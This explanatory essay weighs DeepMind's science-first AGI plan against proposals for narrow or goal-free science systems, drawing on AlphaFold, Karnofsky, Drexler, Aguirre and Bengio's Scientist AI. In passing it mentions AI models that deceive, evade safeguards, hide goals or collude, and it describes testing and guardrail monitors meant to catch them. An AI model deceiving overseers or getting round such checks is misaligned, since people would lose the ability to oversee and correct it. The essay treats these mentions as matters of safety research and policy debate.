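# Science-first AGI: a safer path, or cover for the AGI race?

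## DeepMind, AlphaFold and the two meanings of "science first"

Google DeepMind is a London artificial intelligence laboratory owned by Alphabet, Google's parent company. It is best known for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, and for Gemini, the family of models behind Google's chatbot and the AI answers in its search engine. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, has said for many years that science is the reason to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). He has also said that, given a free choice, he would have built AGI more slowly and made more systems like AlphaFold in the meantime. Some people see AlphaFold as a reason to build narrow scientific systems instead of AGI. Critics of the company say its celebrated science lent respectability to a race for general capability. People on several sides of this dispute use the phrase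 "science first", but they don't always mean the same thing by it.

### The founding plan

Hassabis started DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published, he recalled pitching Britain's few venture capitalists a two-step business plan: solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else. He said the investors were confused, but the founders meant it. "Solve intelligence" meant build AGI, and "everything else" meant, to him, the big questions in science and medicine.

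Hassabis uses "AGI" to mean a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. In the interview *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he suggested one test for AGI, which is to train a system only on what people knew in 1910 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

Hassabis was already describing this two-step plan when DeepMind had little more than 100 research scientists, according to an IBTimes UK report of a talk he gave. He compared the company to the Apollo programme and said it would achieve its goal through general-purpose learning machines. In *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation*, Hassabis (2019) described the mission as answering the world's biggest questions by "understanding and recreating intelligence itself". The Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (2026) reports in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现*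 that he repeated the two steps to the *Wall Street Journal* in October 2026 and put AGI two to three years away. This consistency is decent evidence of what Hassabis believes, but weaker evidence of what the company did.

The main events in that history are below. The first three dates come from *Driving scientific discovery with AI*, the University of Cambridge's report of a lecture Hassabis gave there.

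- 2014: Google buys DeepMind.
- 2016: AlphaGo, a DeepMind program, beats the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go.
- 2020: AlphaFold 2 far outperforms its rivals in a blind test of protein structure prediction.
- 2023: Google merges DeepMind with its Brain research team, as Pichai and Hassabis, in *Google DeepMind*, told staff.
- 2024: Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper share half of the chemistry Nobel, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2024* (2024).
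- August 2026: Hassabis moves from chief executive to chair, a change that Pichai and Hassabis, in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, announced.

### What AlphaFold does

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and that shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold 2 takes in a protein's amino acid sequence along with similar sequences from related proteins. The related sequences help because two positions in the chain that tend to mutate together are probably in contact in the folded protein, as Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021) explain in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*. One part of the network works out how each pair of amino acids is likely to relate, a second part turns those relations into positions in space, and the program feeds its output back through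 the network to refine it. It produces the coordinates of every atom heavier than hydrogen and, for each amino acid, a score that estimates how reliable the prediction is at that point. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) describe training it on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures determined by experiment. They then used a trained network to predict structures for about 350,000 more sequences, kept the predictions with the highest confidence, and trained a new network on both sets.

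The blind test was a competition called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction). John Moult of the University of Maryland and other scientists began it in 1994, after suspicions that some predictors had already known the structures they claimed to predict. Every two years the organisers collect proteins whose structures are not yet public and give teams only the sequences. Teams have three weeks to reply, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, and most of the targets are harder than a structure picked at random from the archive. Assessors who do not know which team made each prediction then compare the predictions with the experimental structures. For the main score, they line up the two structures, count the percentage of positions along the chain that fall within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the right place (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), and average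 the four percentages. A score of about 20 is close to random, and above 95 a prediction is as accurate as a model built from experimental data. AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4. Jumper and colleagues report that its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms), compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

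Some of the assessors could hardly believe it. One of them, Nick Grishin, said the anonymous group was either close to solving the folding problem or had cheated. Lupas and colleagues, who were on the assessment team, could check this with a membrane protein. They had held X-ray data on it for almost a decade without being able to work out its structure, so nobody could have looked up the answer. With AlphaFold 2's models they solved the structure readily. They concluded that the program can predict the structure of most proteins that do fold, provided it has access to the sequence and structure databases. They also made clear that it does not predict the path by which a protein folds, how the protein moves as conditions change, or what it binds to. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind released in 2024, covers some of the binding. Moult told Scientific American that many such problems are still not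 fully solved (*DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*).

### Narrow systems, general systems and checkable outcomes

AlphaFold is a narrow science system, meaning an AI system built to do only one scientific task. It cannot forecast the weather, for which DeepMind built a separate system, or discuss its own predictions in words. A narrow system can still use ideas from elsewhere. AlphaFold 2 relies on attention, a technique that began in language processing, and Hassabis describes it as a specialised system that uses many of the ideas found in general-purpose ones.

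A general-purpose model is trained on broad data and can be used for many unrelated tasks. Gemini, the most relevant example here, can summarise a contract, write software and explain a protein to a student.

A general agent is a general-purpose system that pursues goals by taking many steps in an environment, such as a computer, a game or a laboratory. A model is working as a general agent when it is given control of a computer and told to find the data for a study, analyse them and draft the paper. AlphaGo also planned and acted, but only on a Go board, so it was an agent but not a general one. At Cambridge, Hassabis said the next step was to put planning like AlphaGo's on top of models like Gemini, so that together they could get things done in the real world. By May 2026, he was calling AI agents a "practice run" for AGI, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026).

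A checkable outcome is a result that somebody can test by a procedure independent of the system that produced it. A mathematical proof qualifies if a separate program, called a proof checker, can verify every step, as does a predicted protein structure once a laboratory has determined the real one. Moult thinks DeepMind chose protein structure partly because it could show "in a clean way" whether it had succeeded.

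"Narrow" and "checkable" are different properties. General-purpose models can write proofs that a proof checker accepts, while AlphaFold, a narrow system, has produced a very large number of results that nobody has checked. In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, Hassabis (2024) said that DeepMind had about 170,000 experimental structures as a starting point for training AlphaFold, and that AlphaFold has since predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. For most of those proteins, biologists have only AlphaFold's own confidence score to go on. The score is informative, since Jumper and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between it and the true accuracy on 10,795 protein chains. But the same network produces both the score and the prediction, so biologists can use the score to decide where to be careful, but not as a substitute for an experiment.

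### Two claims in one phrase

When Hassabis puts science first, he usually means that science is the main purpose of AGI. He ended his Nobel lecture by calling AGI the ultimate general-purpose tool for understanding the universe. He told Fortune that the founders wanted DeepMind to be the first company to build AGI, and that they mainly wanted to apply it to science. That goal is not an argument for building scientific systems early. If anything, the 2010 plan, read literally, was to build intelligence first and then apply it to science.

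The other claim is that narrow science systems should come before AGI, which would postpone it, or replace it altogether. Hassabis has endorsed something close to postponement. He said at Stanford that if he could have waved a magic wand, he would have built AGI in a research facility like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where the best scientists would criticise each other's ideas and make sure they understood each step. AGI might then have arrived ten years later, but society would have benefited in the meantime, because the researchers would have broken off parts of the work to make specialised systems, "like more AlphaFolds". In this picture the narrow systems are early products of an AGI programme that continues throughout, whereas somebody who wants them instead of AGI would end the programme.

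A person can hold either claim without the other. Someone who believes that AGI would speed up every science at once may see each year spent on single-purpose systems as a year's delay to cures, and so treat the scientific purpose as a reason to hurry. A structural biologist might want many more systems like AlphaFold and have no use for AGI. An official might want narrow systems to come first because they are easier to test, but expect AGI to matter mainly for the economy or for war.

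Hassabis fully endorses the claim about purpose. He treats the claim about order mostly as a regret, because he says the commercial success of chatbots took the choice away. DeepMind's record does not fit either claim neatly. Hassabis says work on AlphaFold began as soon as the team returned from the AlphaGo match in Seoul, so the company was already working on step two of its plan when step one was far from finished.

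AlphaFold is direct evidence that a narrow system can solve a famous scientific problem, which supports the case for building more of them. It is only indirect evidence for AGI as a scientific tool, because AlphaFold is not AGI and its success on one problem does not show what a general system would do for the rest of science. Advocates of narrow systems are also extrapolating if they expect similar success elsewhere. Protein structure prediction had a fixed question, decades of public data and an agreed way to measure accuracy, and many problems in science have none of these.

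Much of the dispute depends on whether discovery needs general systems. A world without AGI gives up little science if most of the problems worth solving can be put into the form that suited AlphaFold, but it may give up a lot if the hard part is deciding what to ask or connecting evidence from distant fields.

People also disagree about whether checkable systems are safer, because they disagree about how much of the danger from AI lies in errors that a check would catch. A laboratory can confirm that a predicted protein structure is right, but this does not show what somebody will do with the protein or what else the AI system can do.

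Hassabis says that he feared a race years before it came and would have preferred another path. His critics say that DeepMind was pursuing general capability all along, and that its science brought it goodwill and recruits for that purpose. DeepMind announced that aim from the start, so the critics need to show that the science did little to change how the company pursued it. That depends on what else DeepMind was building in the AlphaFold years, and on where its people and computers went once it needed them for Gemini.

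## Hassabis's case for AGI as a tool for science

Hassabis thinks one kind of machine could help chemists, physicists and mathematicians, even though their work seems very different, because many of their problems have the same form. Each problem is a search for a good answer among more possibilities than anyone could list.

### Searching without trying everything

Proteins are his usual example. In Hassabis and Manyika's interview, he put the number of shapes an average protein could take at roughly 10³⁰⁰. A computer that tried a billion billion shapes every second would need about 10²⁸² seconds to try them all, and the universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Go poses the same problem on a smaller scale, with about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions.

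The solution is to learn which possibilities to ignore, and Hassabis describes both AlphaGo and AlphaFold as searching only a tiny fraction of them. AlphaGo learned from human games which moves were plausible, then looked ahead only along those lines. AlphaFold learned the constraints on how a protein chain folds from the known structures (about 150,000, by the count Hassabis gave Manyika), and could then propose a structure for an unfamiliar protein within seconds. His description is literally true of AlphaGo, which compared branches of possible moves, but "search" is partly a figure of speech for AlphaFold, which goes more or less straight to an answer and refines it.

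Hassabis attributes the speed to what he calls precompute. Training a neural network takes an enormous amount of computing, but developers do it only once. The network stores what it has learned in compressed form, so answering each later question takes little computing. In an April 2026 interview with the video journalist Cleo Abram, which Versolexis transcribed, he recalled a 2021 meeting about building a server to which scientists could send their proteins. He worked out on his phone that DeepMind could instead fold all 200 million known proteins within a year. At ten seconds per protein, the job would take one machine about 63 years, or 64 machines about a year.

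He relates this to P versus NP, the question in computer science of whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. He suspects that the answer is no and some problems will stay out of reach of ordinary computers. He claims only that, for many systems found in nature, a trained network can get approximately the right answer in a practical amount of time.

He thinks this works because natural things such as cells, mountains and planetary orbits have lasting structures, and the processes that produce such structures probably have patterns that a network can learn. He conjectures that this holds for most natural systems. AlphaFold is good evidence for it in one field. DeepMind's wider record, which includes weather forecasting and the control of fusion plasmas, is weaker evidence than it looks, because the company picks problems that it expects to suit the method.

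### Choosing the problem

Hassabis told Manyika that DeepMind looks for three things when it decides whether current techniques suit a problem:

- a massive space of combinations to search, perhaps one far too large for brute force;
- enough data to learn a model of that space, or a simulator that can generate more (ideally both);
- a clear objective to maximise or minimise, such as the score in a game or the free energy of a physical system.

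Protein structure meets all these conditions. The possible shapes make up the space, and he says the archive of known structures was just about enough data. The training objective was to match those structures.

A simulator helps where no such archive exists. AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo, had no human games to learn from, only the rules. It began by playing about 100,000 random games against itself. DeepMind trained a second version on those games, tested it against the first, and repeated the cycle. Hassabis told Abram that 16 or 17 rounds took it from random play to better than the world champion, and that he once watched this happen at chess in a single day. But the rules of chess are a perfect simulator of chess, and biologists have nothing like that for a cell. Hassabis has wanted to build a cell simulator for more than 20 years. AlphaFold 3 models how pairs of molecules interact,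 and he would next model a chain of interactions, then perhaps a whole yeast cell. Scientists could then explore on a computer and use the laboratory to check what they found.

Beyond these conditions, Hassabis wants problems whose solutions would bring very large benefits. He pictures knowledge as a tree and calls a problem a root node if solving it opens up whole new branches of research. Protein structure was one, and his other candidates include fusion power, better batteries and room-temperature superconductors.

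The protein example supports this idea for basic biology. Hassabis says more than three million scientists use AlphaFold. Within about a year of its release, teams had combined it with experimental data to work out the structure of the nuclear pore complex, the large ring-shaped gateway into the cell nucleus. The medical benefits are mostly still to come. Hassabis told Abram that knowing a protein's structure is only a small part of discovering a drug, that drugs take ten years to develop on average, and that only about 10% get through every stage of clinical trials. Isomorphic Labs, the drug company he spun out of DeepMind, was then working on 18 or 19 drug programmes.

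### What a general system would add

The argument so far supports narrow science systems. AGI becomes relevant because somebody has to notice that a problem could be treated as a search, choose the objective and judge whether the answer would matter. People did all of that for AlphaFold. Hassabis says asking the right question is the hardest part of science, and in the Manyika interview, published early in 2026, he said AI systems could not yet do it. A machine with every human cognitive ability could, by definition, do it in any field. That does not mean anybody can build such a machine, or that it would ask better questions than today's scientists.

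Another reason he wants one system that knows every subject is that he expects the biggest advances of the next ten to twenty years to come from combining distant fields. He admires Aristotle and Leonardo da Vinci for ignoring the boundaries between fields.

His preference for general systems goes back to the 1990s, when IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. Hassabis, then an undergraduate, was not impressed. Deep Blue could not even play noughts and crosses, and he thought the intelligence was in the programmers and grandmasters who had written its rules. AlphaFold addresses only half of that criticism, because it learned for itself but can still do only one thing.

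Hassabis accepts that specialisation has advantages. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no practical system can be the best at every task. He is impressed that the brain can learn almost anything and can build tools for the rest. If AGI works the same way, it would probably make and use systems like AlphaFold rather than replace them.

Hassabis's "Einstein test" for AGI, in which a system with only the knowledge of 1910 has to arrive at general relativity, is meant to detect the missing ability. At a conference in September 2025, according to The Singju Post's *AI, Creativity, and a Golden Age of Science* (2025), he instead chose 1901 and special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905. The tasks differ because a system trained up to 1910 could read about special relativity, which one trained up to 1901 would have to discover.

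Both versions ask the system to propose a theory, which Hassabis thinks is much harder than proving one. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025), he said he was fairly sure AI would soon solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. He wanted to know whether it could think of problems as interesting as those. He told Manyika that before declaring AGI he would want several examples, such as new physics or a conjecture that mathematicians agreed was important, and then an exhaustive search for flaws.

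The Einstein test is easier to mark than real science because the examiner already knows the right theory. When applied to today's physics, a system that passed could still produce good ideas mixed with many bad ones, and physicists would have to work out which were which.

### The path he says he would have preferred

In an August 2025 interview with the *Guardian*, Hassabis predicted that AI would bring change ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and perhaps ten times faster (Crouse, 2025, *AI Will Be '10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution'*). He also said that, if he had had his way, he would have left AI in the laboratory for longer and "done more things like AlphaFold, maybe cured cancer or something like that". In April 2026, Abram read this remark back to him and asked what had been gained and lost.

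He described to her the same CERN-like collaboration as he had at Stanford, but conceded that it might have taken two decades longer, not just one. In the meantime, he hoped narrow systems would bring benefits such as cures for cancer, new energy sources and new materials.

Hassabis also said the narrow systems could use the general algorithms that researchers were developing for AGI. These systems would therefore partly depend on AGI research, which he wanted to slow down but not give up.

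He gives two reasons why things turned out differently. The first is that language was easier than almost anyone expected. He had thought AI might need one to three more breakthroughs before it could handle concepts and abstractions, but the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) and some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) were enough. The second is that ChatGPT, once OpenAI released it, was far more popular than the leading laboratories had foreseen. He said this led to a "ferocious commercial pressure race", in addition to the rivalry between the United States and China.

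Hassabis thinks the race has had some benefits. Progress is faster, and the public can use systems only three to six months behind those in the laboratories, so society gets used to AI gradually. He also said developers can't fully understand a system until millions of people have tried it, however good their own testing is. If he is right, the closed collaboration he preferred would have understood its systems less well than he hoped. It could have released them to the public in stages, but then AI would not have stayed in the laboratory for very long.

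The slower path would also have delayed AGI's benefits. Hassabis told Perrigo that AGI might help to cure all diseases, and that he would be very worried about society if he did not know something like it was coming. "I think we need the cavalry today," he said. If AGI would do that much good, a delay of ten or twenty years would mean a great many more deaths, unless narrow systems could prevent most of them in the meantime. Hassabis accepts the delay because so much is at stake, but he does not estimate how much of the benefit narrow systems could have delivered.

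### Less time, and a call for safeguards

Hassabis has come to expect AGI sooner. In 2025 he told Perrigo and the September conference that it was five to ten years away. In spring 2026, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*, he saw a "very good chance" of it within five years. In May he told Axios that he still broadly expected it around 2030, but that 2029 was possible. By October his estimate was two to three years, and Kanchwala (2026) quotes him in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* as "updating nearer and nearer".

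In calendar terms, his estimate moved from between 2030 and 2035 to 2028 or 2029. This change is smaller than it sounds, and the new estimate is close to the one his co-founder Shane Legg made in 2010, when he gave AGI twenty years. It is hard to reconcile with what Hassabis said in the Manyika interview, that for the next decade or so scientists should think of AI as a tool, with human experts supplying the hypotheses. AGI as he defines it would form its own hypotheses. The new dates also leave little time to demonstrate the value of narrow systems first, since an average drug takes ten years to develop.

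As Hassabis's forecasts shortened, his requests to governments became more specific. In February 2025 he told Axios (*Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*) that racing makes AI harder to keep safe and that rules work only if most nations agree to them, but he had no particular plan for getting that agreement. In July 2026 he wrote in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that society could deal with the technical risks only if it gave itself enough time, which it was not doing. He now wanted the United States to go first in setting rules.

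Hassabis proposed a standards body like FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices American brokers under federal oversight. Companies with the most capable models would at first submit them voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it showed signs of deception or tried to get around its safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before being deployed in the American market. Hassabis wanted the body running by the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He warned that open-source models, which no government could control, could have dangerous capabilities within 18 months.

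Under the proposal, the standards body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories "if deemed necessary". Hassabis does not offer to slow DeepMind unilaterally or say what would make a slowdown necessary.

In October Hassabis seemed to pull back. He argued against writing rules before people understood the technology better, saying that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation", according to Kanchwala, who draws on a *Wall Street Journal* profile. The same month, at a Dublin summit, Hassabis reportedly warned of a serious security incident within about two years unless governments and companies raised their safety standards. Kanchwala finds the two statements hard to reconcile.

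They are compatible if he means that rules should follow tests that work, which is the order he proposed in July. At Stanford he had asked for "smart regulation" that was "fleet-footed" (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). But he also wrote in July that progress at the frontier was outpacing people's understanding of it. If rules have to wait for understanding, and understanding keeps falling behind, binding rules could easily arrive after AGI. By his own forecast, the voluntary stage and the move to compulsory testing both have to fit into two or three years.

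### Does a closed path justify joining the race?

Hassabis says a slower approach to AGI would have been safer, but competition ruled it out. A critic can reply that DeepMind is part of that competition. Each strong model from Google gives its rivals another reason to hurry, so Hassabis is helping to prevent the slower approach he says he wanted.

The critic can add that Hassabis helped create the race. He founded a company to build AGI, and he told Perrigo that he is an entrepreneur mostly because "that's the fastest way to do things". According to Fortune's list of topics from its interview with him, Google's purchase of DeepMind inspired Elon Musk and Sam Altman to join forces. They later helped found OpenAI, which released ChatGPT.

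In reply, Hassabis told Abram that he is a scientist first but also a pragmatic engineer, and that "we have to deal with the world as we find it". The strongest version of the argument is that DeepMind's departure would not bring back the slower path. The other companies would carry on, and the race would lose a leader who wants AGI mainly for science and is asking for outside tests. Taking part also gives him influence. He spent months briefing the Trump administration, European officials and the heads of other laboratories before publishing his July proposal, and they probably would not have given a former competitor as much time.

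Others in the industry agree about the pressure. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, says each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow everyone down together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) defends his company, Anthropic, with an argument similar to Hassabis's. He argues that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, but he also concludes that developers must now improve their models more slowly.

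This support helps Hassabis, but it also weakens his claim that the path is closed. Competition may well stop one company from slowing down alone, but it is a weaker excuse when the head of a rival laboratory and more than a thousand of the industry's employees want some way to slow down together. Hassabis told Axios that the leaders of the other major laboratories agreed with his proposal at a high level. The justification for his taking part therefore depends on how hard he pushes for an agreement, and the July proposal is the best evidence in his favour.

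But his influence has limits. According to Perrigo, when DeepMind joined Google, Hassabis obtained a pledge that the company would never use its AI for military purposes. Google dropped the pledge about ten years later, and it sells services that include DeepMind's AI to armed forces. Hassabis denied that he had compromised. He said that the world had become more dangerous, that similar technology was now widely available, and that any project's benefits still had to substantially outweigh the risk of harm. His reasons may be good, but Google is no longer bound by a condition he set to keep some control over his technology.

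His position is therefore consistent if DeepMind's presence makes the race safer by more than it speeds it up. He has not shown this, and it would be hard for anyone to measure. He could make the claim easier to test by saying what would change his mind, for example a dangerous result that would lead DeepMind to stop even if its rivals did not. He names no such condition in the July essay or in the interview with Abram.

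## The case for narrow science systems instead of AGI

Some researchers propose doing without AGI, or delaying it until someone can show that it is safe. Hassabis would have liked more time before AGI, but he never proposed doing without it. These researchers think AI could do a great deal for science without AGI, and they often cite AlphaFold as evidence. They disagree about what to build instead. Some want systems limited to one subject, while others would accept a system that covers every subject as long as it only answers questions.

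### Tools and services

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a group that studied the dangers of superhuman AI, for neglecting the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his example of a tool, Google Maps. It plans routes far better than he can, but it pursues no goal. It displays a route, and the driver decides whether to take it.

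*Tools versus agents* quotes his definitions. Both kinds of AI first use the available data to calculate which action would most increase some quantity. A tool then describes that action, its likely effects and some alternatives to the user, whereas an agent carries it out. The difference matters most when the calculation goes wrong. An AI told to prevent human suffering might come up with two plans, to cure every disease or to kill everybody. A person who read both plans would reject the second, but an agent might carry it out.

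This protection depends on the person understanding the plan. Anyone can see what is wrong with a plan to kill everybody, but few people could find a hidden flaw in a thousand-step plan for making a drug.

Karnofsky's definition does not require a tool to be narrow, and he thought AGI itself would be a tool by default. He was therefore predicting what AGI would be like, not asking anyone to give it up. Developers have since put much of their effort into general agents, and Karnofsky now works for one of those developers, Anthropic, according to an interview by the podcast host Rob Wiblin. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern traces Karnofsky's idea to 2011 and, as the title suggests, doubts that tool AIs would stay that way.

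The engineer Eric Drexler questioned whether general intelligence had to belong to a single system. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected that most studies of superintelligence imagined a mind with goals, an idea borrowed from idealised models of human decision-makers. Drexler (2018) had argued in a talk that people should learn from existing AI systems. Developers mostly build systems that each provide a service, and he thought a large enough collection of services could be generally intelligent as a whole. Agents would be one kind of service, which customers could choose whether to buy.

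A laboratory working this way might use one service to search the literature, AlphaFold to predict a protein's structure and a third to suggest molecules that bind to it. The scientists would connect the steps and decide what to do next. But Drexler's services include AI research itself, so the collection could keep improving even if every part were narrow. His model is a way to get most of AGI's expected benefits without building one unified artificial mind, but it sets no limit on how capable the whole collection becomes.

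### Proposals to stop short of AGI

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce the risks from AI. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023, substantially revised in March 2025), he argues for preventing the development of AGI and superintelligence and building other things instead.

On the website for the essay Keep the Future Human, Aguirre defines AGI differently from Hassabis, as a combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. In an interview with the podcast network TWiT, he said intelligence means matching or exceeding human performance, generality means doing so in many fields, and autonomy means pursuing goals independently. He said most of today's systems are tools that "sit there until you ask them to do something".

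Keep the Future Human objects to AGI, which it defines as a system that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold is extremely capable, but only at one task, and it does nothing until somebody gives it a sequence. A self-driving car acts by itself but can only drive. A chatbot that only answers questions is general and intelligent but has little autonomy. None of these would be AGI by that definition. Keep the Future Human would postpone systems high in all three properties indefinitely rather than ban them permanently, saying they "must not be built until we can guarantee they are secure".

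Some of these examples are closer to the limit than others. A developer can turn a chatbot into an agent by giving it a goal and control of a computer, but no such change would enable AlphaFold to plan a cyberattack. This is a good reason to prefer narrow systems to general ones that merely wait for instructions. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who co-founded the institute with Aguirre, has also used AlphaFold as an example of the kind of AI he wants.

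In October 2025 a public statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that tens of thousands of people signed the statement. Superintelligence usually means AI that is much better than people at every cognitive task, so someone who wanted to build human-level AGI and stop there could have signed too.

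Scher and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (the group Karnofsky criticised, since renamed) go further. They have drafted a treaty to stop AI progress before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research. The treaty would still allow narrow systems that governments considered safe.

### Scientist AI: general knowledge without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, thinks a general AI system could be safe if, unlike the agents that companies are building, it had no goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose this alternative in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, but they also call narrow AI an obvious way to reduce the danger.

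They argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and the ability to act on the world, which they call affordances. They adapted this scheme from Tegmark and the AI researcher David Krueger. Removing any one of the three should remove most of the risk of people losing control of the system. Narrow systems have limited intelligence. Bengio's proposed Scientist AI would keep the intelligence but have no goals and be able to do almost nothing except give probabilities.

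Its first part is a world model, which generates theories to explain a set of observations. Each theory is a set of causes and effects written as statements that people can read. The world model gives more weight to theories that fit the data well and to shorter theories. Each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its starting weight, so a theory ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight.

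The second part, the inference machine, is a neural network that estimates how likely an answer is to be correct. Ideally it would ask what each theory predicts and average the results by weight:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

The sum runs over all the theories. Suppose two theories explain the data on a new drug equally well, but one predicts that the drug will damage the liver and the other that it will not. The right answer is a 50% chance of damage. Ordinary training can produce a network that relies on only one theory and gives a confident answer. Nobody can list every theory, so the inference machine has to approximate the sum. It can practise on examples that the world model generates, much as AlphaZero learned from games it played against itself.

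Bengio and his colleagues also want the system to treat what people write as evidence rather than something to imitate. If a document contains the sentence "this drug is safe", the system would take as fact only that somebody wrote it. The writer may have done so because the drug is safe, or because they were paid to. Users could then ask whether the drug is safe, rather than what a person would probably write about it.

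In research, Scientist AI would start from existing data, propose competing theories and suggest the experiments most likely to distinguish between them. People would decide which experiments to run and add the results to the data, and the cycle would repeat. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues cite AlphaFold as the best-known sign that scientific progress does not always need agents. They also suggest using a general Scientist AI to train narrow systems with knowledge of only one field.

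Scientist AI would therefore be general without being an agent. Whether it would be AGI depends on the definition. It would not be AGI by Aguirre's definition, because it would have no autonomy. But it could be quite close by Hassabis's definition, because a system that could propose good theories in every field would have the ability he considers most obviously missing from today's AI.

### What Bengio has shown, and what he is building now

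Bengio launched the Montreal non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to develop the idea, as Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports. In January 2026 he told Fortune that his optimism about AI safety had risen "by a big margin" over the previous year. LawZero published the mathematics behind that optimism in July.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, begin with the way the system learns. Training would score its predictions only against a fixed set of data, never by what happened after somebody used them. The system would therefore get no reward for influencing the world. They then prove, under stated assumptions, that

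P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

Among predictors that do equally well at the training task, some share may be dangerous. R is the largest such share at any level of performance, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

Those numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured R or C for a real system. The researchers expect R to be tiny because a serious catastrophe would require many mutually consistent false answers about safety, which very few predictors would give by chance. They expect C to be small because training would never reward harmful consequences. This is plausible, but C could still be large if good predictors tended to develop goals for some other reason. The researchers reply that a hidden goal would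 either show up in the system's explanations or cause a pattern of errors that training penalises. Experiments would have to establish whether this holds for a large network.

The proof also does not cover people who misuse the predictor, honest mistakes, or agents that use the predictor as a component. The system must separate claims from facts before it learns from them. Bengio and colleagues specify what this step must achieve but do not yet have a finished algorithm for it.

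In April 2026, Bengio told Wiblin that he was now designing an agent too, because the world wants agents. The agent would use the honest predictor to estimate how likely each possible action was to achieve the user's goal and a separate safety goal, then choose an action based on those estimates. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) confirms that this is current research and that the published safety argument does not cover it. If he succeeds, Scientist AI will be a way to build safer general agents as well as an alternative to them.

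The predictor would probably first serve as a guardrail that estimates the risk that another AI's proposed action would cause harm, and blocks the action if that risk is too high. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch, and recommends combining the predictor's estimate with independent checks.

Money and time are the practical obstacles. LawZero had raised about $35 million by April, and training a full-scale version from scratch would cost billions. Bengio hoped for a stronger demonstration within a year or two, which is about when Hassabis now expects AGI. When Wiblin suggested it might come too late, Bengio replied that even a 1% chance of everyone dying was unacceptable, so people should try several approaches at once. That is a good reason to fund the research, but Scientist AI is not yet available to a government that has to choose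 a policy now. In an October essay for the news site Transformer, Bengio (2026) called on employees who prioritise safety to leave the frontier AI companies.

### Narrow, non-agentic and checkable

"Non-agentic" is a third property, separate from "narrow" and "checkable", and the table lists a real system for every combination. Ithaca is a DeepMind model that restores damaged Greek inscriptions. A base language model, such as the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1, is trained only to predict text.

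| | Checkable outcome | Outcome that is hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, not an agent | AlphaFold, on a protein whose structure a laboratory can determine | Ithaca, on words that survive nowhere else |
| Narrow, an agent | AlphaZero, trying to win at chess | YouTube's recommendation system, if the aim is to serve viewers' long-term interests |
| General, not an agent | Llama 3.1's base version, completing a program that has tests | Llama 3.1's base version, completing an essay on ethics |
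| General, an agent | Gemini, told to repair software that has tests | Gemini, told to plan a ten-year research programme |

Gemini appears twice because its results are easier to check on some tasks than on others. Agency is a matter of degree. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and his colleagues argue that a base language model has no goals, but developers usually give it some when they train it to follow instructions and please human raters. An ordinary chatbot therefore falls between the last two rows. They also think narrow agents, such as self-driving cars, might be safe enough to use because these agents can do so little outside their field, although several could still collude.

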